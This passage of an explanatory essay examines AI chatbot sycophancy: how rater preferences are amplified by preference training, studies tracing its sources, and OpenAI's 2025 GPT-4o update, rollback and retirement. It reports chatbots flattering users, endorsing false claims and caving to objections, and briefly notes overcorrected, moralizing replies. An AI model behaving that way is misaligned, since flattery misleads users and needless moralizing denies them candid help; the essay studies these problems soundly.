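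That leaves very different conclusions possible. If the average ideal point is 66%, current chatbots are slightly less agreeable than users want. If it is 62%, they are as agreeable as users want. If it is 50%, users want an even balance of arguments, and current chatbots agree with them too much. Only the last case would point clearly to companies' choices as a cause, and testing it would require a chatbot well below 62%.

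Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral chatbot was probably less sycophantic than current chatbots, and fewer people chose it than the supportive one. This suggests that people prefer somewhat more sycophancy than the neutral chatbot showed, at least for personal advice. But the study didn't include an ordinary chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have preferred one to both of these.

The rising side of the curve is therefore fairly well supported, although two of the three studies behind it compared agreement with outright opposition. The falling side depends on a single experiment, which found small effects and covered mostly impersonal topics. No study has shown that people start to dislike more agreement in conversations about politics or their private lives. On those topics the curve might keep rising well past the current level of agreement, so a single curve may not fit all topics.

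An average curve can also hide differences between people, since the same hump could appear if everyone wanted moderate agreement or if some wanted none and others wanted a great deal. Ibrahim and colleagues found a small majority for support and sizeable minorities for each alternative, which suggests that preferences do vary. Such variation would give companies a reason to adjust agreement for each user.

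LaMontagne reports that Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo are running an experiment at MIT that gives people AI tools set to different levels of sycophancy and varies the accuracy of the answers separately from their tone. They are mainly measuring how much people rely on the advice and how well they decide. The experiment may therefore identify the level of sycophancy that helps users most, which need not be the level they like best.

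How strongly users react to changes in agreeableness matters as much as which level they like best. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants hardly reacted when the share of supporting considerations rose from 62% to 77%. However, a rating given after a four-minute chat is a poor guide to whether someone will still be a customer a year later. If paying customers are equally indifferent, a company could make its chatbot a lot more or less agreeable without losing many of them, and its own aims and training methods would largely determine the level. Local newspapers had much less freedom to depart from their readers' tastes, by Gentzkow and Shapiro's main estimate.

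## How approval ratings become agreement in training

When a company trains a chatbot on people's ratings, even a modest preference for agreement among raters, like the one in most of the experiments, can lead the chatbot to agree almost every time.

### From a comparison to a habit

Raters usually compare two answers to the same message and pick the better one. The reward model learns from these choices to give every answer a score, and the gap between two scores should match how often raters pick one answer over the other:

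odds of picking A over B = exp(reward of A − reward of B)

Suppose a user describes a quarrel with her sister. One answer takes her side, the other is more candid, and raters pick the agreeable one 55% of the time. The odds are 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. The natural log of that is 0.20, so the agreeable answer's reward must be 0.20 higher than the candid one's.

Next, the company adjusts the chatbot to earn high rewards. Reward alone is a risky target, because the chatbot may end up giving strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Training therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the company looks for the chatbot with the highest value of:

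average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much a set of probabilities has changed. The best solution multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means that the results must still be rescaled to add up to 100%. The company chooses β. A smaller β reduces the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so training favours high rewards more strongly. The table shows how often the chatbot in the example gives the agreeable answer after training.

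| β | Started at 50% | Started at 10% | Started at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 12% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 45% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 86% | 36% |

If β is 1 and the chatbot starts by siding with the user 50% of the time, it ends up doing so as often as the raters prefer it. If β is 0.05, it ends up siding with the user 98% of the time, even though the raters' preferences are the same in every row.

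Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and point out that training changes little when the starting model almost always gives the same kind of answer. It is therefore harder to make a model sycophantic about the capital of France, if it almost always answers Paris, than about a family quarrel in which it might take either side. Real training only approximates the formula, because reward models learn from a limited number of ratings and the chatbot may not reach the exact solution.

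### How far ratings favour agreement

The 55% in the example is realistic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, which Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had collected to make its models more helpful. They had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how much each feature influenced the rater's choice. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of that choice, though not always the best. Raters also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

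Raters' preference for social sycophancy is similarly small. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,445 requests for advice. The preferred answers validated the user's feelings 38% of the time, against 33% for the rejected ones, and avoided direct guidance 58% of the time, against 54%. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing of the problem. Raters' preferences therefore don't obviously explain why the 11 models tested in the paper accepted that framing in 88% of advice requests, compared with 60% for human advisers.

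An agreeable answer may also win because the user is right. To account for this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI grader on three collections of human ratings to judge how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. The third column of the table leaves out comparisons in which the two answers were equally agreeable. The last column covers false claims about morality or relationships and gives the share of comparisons won by the more agreeable answer minus the share won by the less agreeable one.

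| Ratings | Who chose | Wins for the more agreeable answer | Lead when the user was wrong on a moral or personal matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers acting as users | 59% | +3 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website that compares models | 59% | +23 points |
| Community Alignment | Raters recruited in five countries | 52% | −2 points |

The more agreeable answer won more often in all three collections, often by the widest margin where agreement was appropriate. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, for example, it led by about 14 points when the user had made a correct factual claim. The preference for agreeable answers is therefore partly a preference for good ones. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues note, this could still cause sycophancy, because a model trained on many users who happen to be right may learn that agreement is rewarded in general.

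The Chatbot Arena result is more worrying because its voters, the closest of the three groups to ordinary users, strongly favoured agreement on moral and personal matters even when it wasn't warranted. The preference for agreement was small on average but much larger on these subjects, where people are least likely to discover a mistake.

### When training amplifies the lean

In Shapira and colleagues' theory, optimization magnifies a gap in rewards but can't create one. To see how common such gaps are, they took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion from the user or an objection to the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that agreed had a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

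They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Considering more answers optimizes harder for reward, with much the same effect as lowering β. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on the others. Harder optimization therefore made the model more honest on most of these questions, which is less alarming than the worked example suggests.

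An average reward can be misleading, however, because strong optimisation favours the few answers with the highest scores. Suppose half of a model's answers are candid, with a reward of 0. Another 45% are clumsily agreeable, with a reward of −0.3, and 5% are charmingly agreeable, with a reward of 0.5. On average, raters prefer the candid answers. Mild training (β = 1) lowers the share of agreeable answers from 50% to 45%, but stronger training (β = 0.1) raises it to 94%, nearly all of them charmingly agreeable. A company could therefore find that mild training reduced sycophancy and wrongly conclude that stronger training would reduce it further.

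Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects in Claude 2, a commercial model. When they used its reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers, sycophancy about facts decreased. But during Claude 2's training, the model increasingly tailored its feedback on arguments to what the user said they liked. It also became more likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, a form of sycophancy that had decreased in the first test.

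Such mixed results may arise partly because raters reward several things at once. Suppose correctness is worth 0.4 and agreement 0.2. Endorsing a user's false claim then scores 0.2 less than correcting it, while agreeing with a user's opinion scores 0.2 more than disagreeing. Training on these ratings would make a chatbot more honest about facts but more flattering about opinions. If β is 0.1 and the chatbot initially endorses both the claim and the opinion 50% of the time, it would end up endorsing the claim 12% of the time and the opinion 88% of the time.

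### Sycophancy that doesn't come from raters

Some sycophancy is already present before preference training, a late stage, begins. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three small open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers have released a version from each stage of training. They tested every version for giving way to the user on facts, echoing the user's opinions and social sycophancy.

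On the social test, the models scored 41–53% after pretraining. Training on examples of good answers raised the scores to 75–84%, and preference training then changed them by no more than 4 points. Across all three tests and all three models, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The training on good answers also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as the preference training.

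Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may matter more than people's preferences. But they acknowledge that larger commercial models, which had already been through preference training, wrote many of the example answers. Raters' preferences could therefore have influenced the small models indirectly.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect of preference training in OLMo 3. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to its answers with remarks such as "That's wrong!". It gave in 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards.

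Human raters had little to do with this increase. For half of the comparisons, OLMo 3's developers assumed that a large model, Qwen3-32B, writes better answers than a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 chose the better answer. Blank and colleagues traced most of the increase to the Qwen pairs. The larger Qwen model gave way to objections about 22 times as often as the smaller one. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on these pairs alone, it gave way 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%.

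The comparisons contained no examples of a model giving in to a user. Only 4% were conversations with more than one turn, and 11 of about 260,000 involved a user correcting a fact. Sycophancy could still spread through the reward formula. If the larger model's answer always wins, the reward that best fits the data is higher for answers that the larger model is more likely to write than the smaller one. Training then magnifies every difference between the two models, including how readily they give in to users.

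The two studies disagree less than they seem to. When Yang and colleagues tested whether models give way on facts, preference training raised OLMo 3's score only from 60.5% to 63.8%, but the objections in their test included detailed arguments and citations. A model that already yields to strong objections most of the time has less room to get worse. Both studies also found that preference training slightly reduced this behaviour in Tülu 3, whose developers drew the competing answers from a varied pool of models.

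AI judges are another source of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for 20 desirable qualities. Nobody had asked for sycophancy, but the instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each quality, they trained a small model with these instructions and again with instructions that rewarded the opposite quality. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% after training for the desirable qualities and 36.9% after training for their opposites, and the gap was still growing when training stopped. They had picked qualities likely to increase such agreement; among 20 chosen at random, some increased it and others reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can cause sycophancy by accident, but not how often this happens.

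### Whose preferences the ratings record

Even when people supply the ratings, they may not be expressing what users want. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can apply the company's standards to more cases than its staff have time for, provide independent evidence about what is true or what the public thinks, or decide on the public's behalf how the model should behave.

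Companies have given raters different amounts of freedom. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers wrote of an early model that "we are aligning to our preferences". They wrote the instructions, answered raters' questions and screened out most candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If raters trained in this way reward agreement, they may be following the company's idea of a good answer, in which case the cause would be the provider's choices. Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, so those ratings are better evidence of people's own tastes.

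People rating answers to someone else's messages have less reason to want agreement than the person who wrote them. Shapira and colleagues suggest that models become more sycophantic if the same people write the messages and rate the answers, because those people will favour answers that match their own beliefs. They haven't tested this, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures fit it. When more was at stake for the user, the lead of agreeable answers grew from 8 to 16 points among Chatbot Arena's voters but shrank from 12.5 to 3 points among HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, who were only playing the user. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two groups also saw different questions and answers. If the explanation is right, though, ratings from hired raters understate how much users reward agreement, and a company that switches to feedback from its users should expect a more sycophantic chatbot.

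Raters also often can't tell which answer is true. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers a user's false belief and two answers, one that corrected it and one that argued persuasively for it. The raters didn't hold the belief themselves and couldn't look it up online. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. Like the boss in Prendergast's theory of yes men, they rewarded what seemed right to them. Raters can therefore prefer a persuasive falsehood even if nobody wants to hear it.

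A rating also doesn't show how the advice worked out. Someone who liked hearing that she was right about her sister might rate the same answer lower a month later. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that raters usually judge a single session, while the outcomes that matter in personal advice, such as regret or a repaired friendship, come days or weeks later. Companies could ask users about these outcomes later, but the answers would be scarce and hard to trace to a particular reply, so they train on immediate approval, which is plentiful.

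Some ratings may not reflect a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an opinion on the spot when asked. When they removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority judgement of harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. This result doesn't show whether inconsistent raters also favour agreement. Random errors would tend to pull a 55% preference towards 50%, while a consistent habit, such as choosing the friendlier answer when in doubt, would look like a real preference.

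### Demand, supply or both

One can argue that sycophancy learned from human ratings is demand-side even if training magnifies it, because the ratings determine its direction. If raters picked the agreeable answer 45% of the time instead of 55%, the same training with β at 0.05 would reduce agreeable answers from 50% of the chatbot's output to 2%. A company whose chatbot nearly always gives the more popular answer is also doing what most businesses do. A café with room for one flavour of ice cream stocks the favourite, even if it is only slightly more popular than the others. By Gentzkow and Shapiro's standard, a newspaper's slant is demand-driven if it is the slant that sells best, even if readers only slightly prefer it.

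The opposing argument is that users gain very little from the extra agreement. In the worked example, a chatbot that takes the user's side half the time gives raters the answer they would have picked in 50% of cases. If the company trains it to take the user's side 98% of the time, that figure rises only to 55%. The large minority who preferred candour now hardly ever get it, even though a chatbot can answer different people differently.

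The company also decides who rates the answers, what instructions the raters get, how hard to optimize for their ratings, and how much weight to give approval relative to accuracy. OpenAI blamed the sycophancy of its 2025 GPT-4o update partly on the weight it had given to users' short-term feedback. Users can't see these decisions, and competition will correct them only if users notice the result and leave.

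Both arguments are sound. Where people supply the ratings, their tastes and mistakes largely explain why training favours agreement at all, while the company's choices largely explain how strongly it does so. The preference pairs that made OLMo 3 more sycophantic are a clearer case of a provider's choices causing sycophancy, because no user or human rater had asked for the behaviour the model learned from them. Users' tastes could have contributed only indirectly, by shaping the models that wrote and judged the answers.

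### Training for less agreement

If the company's choices determine how far sycophancy goes, the company should be able to reduce it without waiting for users' tastes to change. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the chatbot endorses a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing sycophancy, but they don't train a model with it. If the agreeable answer in the worked example had endorsed a false belief, the penalty would be 0.20, which cancels the answer's advantage and leaves the chatbot at 50% for any β. The method requires a reliable way to detect unwarranted agreement during training, and a chatbot might learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

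Cheng and colleagues retrained a small version of Meta's Llama on new comparisons in which the validating answer was marked as better only if human advisers had also validated the user. When users asked for advice, the original model validated them 59 percentage points more often than people did. Training against several forms of social sycophancy at once reduced the gap to 38 points. After training against unwarranted validation alone, the model validated users 12 points less often than people did, so training can overshoot. Training was much less effective at getting the model to question a user's framing.

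A gentler method is to make candid answers more appealing. In Sharma and colleagues' study, the reward model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower almost half the time. Some of the apparent demand for agreement may therefore be a dislike of curt answers. Cheng and colleagues suggest adding answers to the training data that are candid, polite and well written.

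It is still unclear whether users would like the resulting chatbots as much. Cheng and colleagues checked the quality of their retrained model's answers with an automated scorer, which is itself a reward model, and they leave the effect on users' experience open. A reward model trained on people's approval may favor agreement as they do, or its scores may not reflect what they would notice over weeks of use.

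## What happened when OpenAI changed how agreeable ChatGPT was

In 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT more agreeable and then less agreeable while hundreds of millions of people were using it. The changes fall short of a natural experiment, in which one cause changes and the others stay nearly fixed, because each altered several features at once and OpenAI keeps most of its user data private. They still provide evidence that laboratory studies lack, including how the company responded when users objected.

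### The April 2025 update

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, and OpenAI was training it on users' choices well before the update that caused the trouble. In *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, ziyunli quotes *Wall Street Journal* reporting that ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and engineers trained GPT-4o on which ones they picked. Early versions that relied heavily on this method barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. But users liked GPT-4o, so engineers kept using the method in later updates. Some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

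For the update that reached all users on April 25, 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran A/B tests, which assign small groups of users to different versions of a product. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes the results. Staff called the winning version HH. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

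Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI described the concerns more mildly, writing that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off and that some were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. The company had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impressions against good scores and happy users, and it launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

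ChatGPT's most vocal users complained immediately. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. Another asked whether he was among the smartest, kindest and most moral people who had ever lived, and the chatbot told him he might be closer to that than he realized. OpenAI edited the system prompt on Sunday night, two days after completing the launch, and began restoring an earlier version of the model on Monday.

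That earlier version, from late March, was milder than the one OpenAI withdrew, but the company considered it too sycophantic as well. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT annoying. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. If the same update makes a model better at mathematics and more agreeable, a provider may release a more agreeable model than either it or its users would choose if the two changes could be separated.

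### Two readings of the launch

On one reading, OpenAI followed its users' approval. It launched HH because they preferred it in the tests. Their return visits are stronger evidence of that preference than their ratings, because coming back takes more time than giving a thumbs-up. GPT-4o's earlier success also supports this reading. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved too much*, which reproduces a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that people inside the company believed the model had helped to increase daily users sharply in 2024 and 2025.

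The other reading is that OpenAI chose a poor measure of what users wanted. OpenAI's own view is closer to this one. The company blamed its reliance on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

On both readings, users' immediate reactions favoured HH. The readings differ on what the same users would have preferred after several months, or on reflection, which nobody could find out because OpenAI withdrew the update too soon.

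The A/B test also doesn't show that users came back for the flattery. HH differed from its predecessor in several ways, and Altman announced it as an improvement in both intelligence and personality. Some users may have returned for better answers and put up with the praise, as Conlon and Schwardmann's participants may have done. A test of two versions that differed only in how much they agreed with people would have shown whether this was the case, but OpenAI hasn't reported one.

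The complaints are no better as a measure of average taste, because people who mock a chatbot on X or Reddit may care more about candour than the people who quietly enjoyed HH. The test and the launch may also have produced such different reactions because testers saw only their own conversations and might have believed that their ideas really were brilliant. After the launch, people compared answers online and could see that ChatGPT was calling everyone's ideas brilliant. If that changed their minds, at least some of the demand in the test came from mistaking agreement for an honest opinion.

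Reddit users were still divided later in the year. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* analysed about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from July to December 2025. About 9.5% of the discussion was negative about sycophancy or related behaviour, and about 10% was positive. These are rough estimates from counts of emotional words. The positive comments often came from people who were isolated, had been through trauma or were struggling with their mental health.

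The withdrawal counts against the simplest version of the first reading, because a company that only followed approval ratings would have kept the version that won its tests. OpenAI may have feared that the ridicule would eventually cost it customers, which would still be a response to demand, or it may have been worried about the harm. Either way, it had evidence from its own staff before the launch and gave it less weight than the users' scores. Users' approval seems to explain why training pushed GPT-4o towards agreement, but the company's choice of rewards and tests better explains why HH was released.

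### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to be less sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company graded the model's answers for sycophancy and used the grades as a reward in training, which is similar to the penalty Shapira and colleagues propose. On a fixed set of test messages, the main GPT-5 model had a sycophancy score of 0.052, lower than GPT-4o's 0.145. In early A/B tests with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

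OpenAI made these measurements itself, and a model trained to satisfy a grader may do better with that grader than with its users. Still, the drop is large enough to suggest that OpenAI could reduce sycophancy through training.

It is harder to tell whether users accepted the change. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning when it launched GPT-5, and protests began within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, the company reversed the decision within 24 hours because of requests from paying customers and restored GPT-4o for them, but free users had to stay with GPT-5.

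Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, compared Reddit posts from before and after each major model release. After GPT-5 came out, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive posts fell by 3.5 points. No other OpenAI release in their study was received as badly. They caution that Reddit's users are probably more technically engaged than the average chatbot user.

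The reaction is not clear evidence of demand for sycophancy, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in other ways too. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists several other problems with the launch. The router, which decides which version of GPT-5 answers a message, was broken. OpenAI temporarily imposed severe usage limits, which people expected to be permanent. Many users found the new personality off-putting, and for ordinary purposes the model didn't seem noticeably more intelligent than GPT-4o. Rahimzadeh and colleagues also found more complaints about forced upgrades, declining performance and inconsistent answers. Some people said the change had broken their writing or coding routines.

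OpenAI could separate some of these causes with its own data. It ran A/B tests of GPT-5 before the public argument began, when test users had not yet permanently lost access to GPT-4o. It reported how much less sycophantic GPT-5's answers were in those tests, but not whether the people who received them returned to ChatGPT more or less often.

### What the protesters wanted

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzes 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o, for example as a companion, and about 13% said the user relied on it for work or other practical purposes. Many people also resented losing the choice of model. One user dismissed GPT-5's greater ability, writing that "a lot of smart people are assholes."

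A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), covers the whole dispute, using 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to sort the posts by topic. Nearly 23,000 gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or objecting to its removal. The table shows how common each reason was among those posts. A post could count under two reasons.

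| Reason | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of the answers | 31% |
| Users' rights, including choice and fair treatment | 29% |
| Lack of an equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal support and a shared working history | 11% |

None of these reasons is the same as wanting to be told one is right. Someone who misses GPT-4o's warmth may want a friendly assistant that also corrects mistakes. But people seldom call what they like sycophancy, and a chatbot that always takes their side may well seem trustworthy and understanding. We can't tell from the posts which of these people wanted, because GPT-4o was both warm and agreeable.

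They also can't show how many people felt this way. Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts, fewer than one for every 100,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. Lai's came from only 381. The protest shows that some people preferred GPT-4o strongly enough to make OpenAI change its plans within a day, but not that this preference was common. A company has good reason to listen to paying customers who threaten to leave, even if they are a small group.

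Later in August, OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the announcement, which promised small touches such as "Good question" and reported no increase in sycophancy in internal tests. This suggests that OpenAI was trying to restore the warmth without the agreement, which fits the finding by Cheng, Lee and colleagues that support did little to raise trust in an adviser who was already friendly. Whether the change avoided sycophancy depends on what counts as sycophancy. "Good question" is flattery if the question was poor, and the developer who started the thread soon complained that the phrase was appearing where it hadn't before.

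### Pressure to increase use

OpenAI did not always pay much attention to how often people used its products. In early 2023, Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, arranged to track its use by the hour, day, week and month, and some colleagues asked why that mattered. By April 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure of success. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and argues that people return to a product because it is useful.

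In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the company's internal messages. An accompanying memo set a goal to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman declared a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he delayed work on advertising and autonomous agents so staff could focus on improving ChatGPT.

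Turley's message is the best available sign that making ChatGPT less validating hurt OpenAI commercially, because he could see usage figures that outsiders can't. However, he was trying to persuade employees to act quickly, and "connecting" might refer to GPT-5's tone as much as to its willingness to disagree. ChatGPT also missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The shortfall is weak evidence about the effect of sycophancy, because rivals were improving over the same period and a company can miss a growth target without losing any users.

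The targets are also ambiguous evidence about the company's motives. Faster or more accurate answers might achieve a goal of 5% more daily users without flattery. But the goal gives managers a reason to prefer an agreeable version when people return to it more often in a test, as they did with HH. Return rates don't show whether those users were better off.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

In October 2025 Altman promised that paying adults would keep GPT-4o for the time being. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) said that people who had asked for GPT-4o back the previous summer needed time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. Their feedback had shaped two newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

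That figure understates how many people still wanted the more agreeable model once they had an alternative. GPT-4o was available only to people who paid at least $20 a month, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat, To Vima reports. If one ChatGPT user in 20 was paying, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o. Even 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against retiring GPT-4o.

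GPT-4o had also become a less reliable source of comfort. Wu notes that since September 2025, ChatGPT had sometimes switched to a different model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional subjects, whichever model the user had selected. Some people who had valued GPT-4o for those conversations may have stopped choosing it for that reason. Others may have been content with GPT-5.2 because it was warmer than GPT-5. We therefore can't tell from the 0.1% figure whether people had stopped wanting agreement or were getting enough of it elsewhere.

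Still, the figure makes it unlikely that most paying users felt strongly about GPT-4o in particular. OpenAI also analyzed conversations after the launch of GPT-5 and found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in only 0.15% of users, though they may not be the same people who kept choosing GPT-4o.

We can learn more about the company from its retirement of GPT-4o. OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were removing the model partly because they found it hard to contain its potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer models, according to people interviewed by the *Wall Street Journal*. Some customers were paying for GPT-4o and selecting it every day, so a provider that simply matched each group's tastes would have kept it as an option. But the decision doesn't prove that OpenAI put safety above profit, since running an old model costs money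 and the company was facing lawsuits over harm to GPT-4o's users.

### Personality settings

Since the April update, OpenAI has given users more control over ChatGPT's manner. On the day it launched GPT-5, it introduced four optional personalities. *GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy* (Çıtak, 2025) describes them as a measure against sycophancy. By late 2025 the options included "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", and by January 2026 users could also adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm.

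Figures on these settings could show that users' preferences conflict, if many chose a candid personality but gave a thumbs-up to agreeable answers. OpenAI gave no such figures when it cited the new settings as a reason for retiring GPT-4o. Raphaël Raux, one of the MIT researchers studying sycophancy, told LaMontagne that developers disclose little about how they adjust sycophancy or whether the adjustments help.

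The nearest substitute comes from the Reddit discussions of late 2025, about 8% of which dealt with custom prompts or instructions for making ChatGPT less sycophantic. Some people told it to challenge their reasoning, and others learned to ask questions without revealing which answer they hoped for. These users wanted less agreement than the default provided, but people who discuss the problem on a forum may not be typical. Most people probably never open the settings menu, so even complete figures would partly reflect the habit of leaving defaults unchanged.

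## Comparing companies' models and comparing their users

Outsiders can't see OpenAI's usage data, but they can send the same message to several companies' chatbots, or pose as different kinds of user to one chatbot. Both comparisons resemble Gentzkow and Shapiro's work on newspapers. The companies' choices matter if their chatbots treat the same user differently. If one chatbot treats different users differently, it is adapting to them, though not necessarily because they want it to.

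### The same messages to different companies

Conlon and Schwardmann, who ran the experiment on decisions, also made the widest comparison of companies' models. They wrote 60 opening messages, one for each of the two leanings a user could have on each of their 30 decisions, and sent them to 54 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and xAI. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then counted how many considerations in each reply supported the user's leaning and how many opposed it.

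All 54 models gave more supporting than opposing considerations. About two-thirds were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the version instructed to make users feel confident. The first few models on the market were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones. Sycophancy has risen slightly since 2024, but the increase is small enough to be due to chance. Even if it were real, models would take about ten years at that rate to become as sycophantic as the experiment's more sycophantic version.

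The survey probably understates the differences between companies' products. Every model received the same instructions, including one to keep replies to about two sentences, instead of the system prompts that companies write for their own chatbots. In about a quarter of cases, the replies contained no considerations on either side. Conlon and Schwardmann scored these as evenly balanced, which pulls the models' averages closer together.

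Models differ more in how they respond to personal conflicts. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on ten conflicts adapted from Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The share of replies that didn't even hint that the user was at fault was 30% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 36% for Claude Sonnet 4, 41% for GPT-5.1, 61% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 73% for GPT-4.1 Mini.

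The two OpenAI models came out seven months apart, and users' tastes are unlikely to have changed enough in that time to explain a gap of 32 percentage points. GPT-4.1 Mini is smaller and cheaper, which may account for some of the gap. OpenAI had also started to train its models against sycophancy. In either case, the difference comes from what OpenAI built.

Gemini was the least sycophantic of the five models Jain and colleagues tested, but PulseAugur's *New Index Measures AI Sycophancy, Claude Least, Grok/Gemini Most* summarizes a test of eight models in which it was among the most sycophantic. The new index measures how far a model's support for a claim shifts with the user's prompt. The shift was largest when users asked for a piece of writing or when the model's own position was weak. The two tests measure different behaviours, as do SycEval and ELEPHANT, on which Gemini's ranks also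 conflict.

Providers also change the level of sycophancy from one model to the next. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, its term for replies that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. This is the company's own assessment, but it suggests that developers reducing sycophancy have to avoid overcorrecting.

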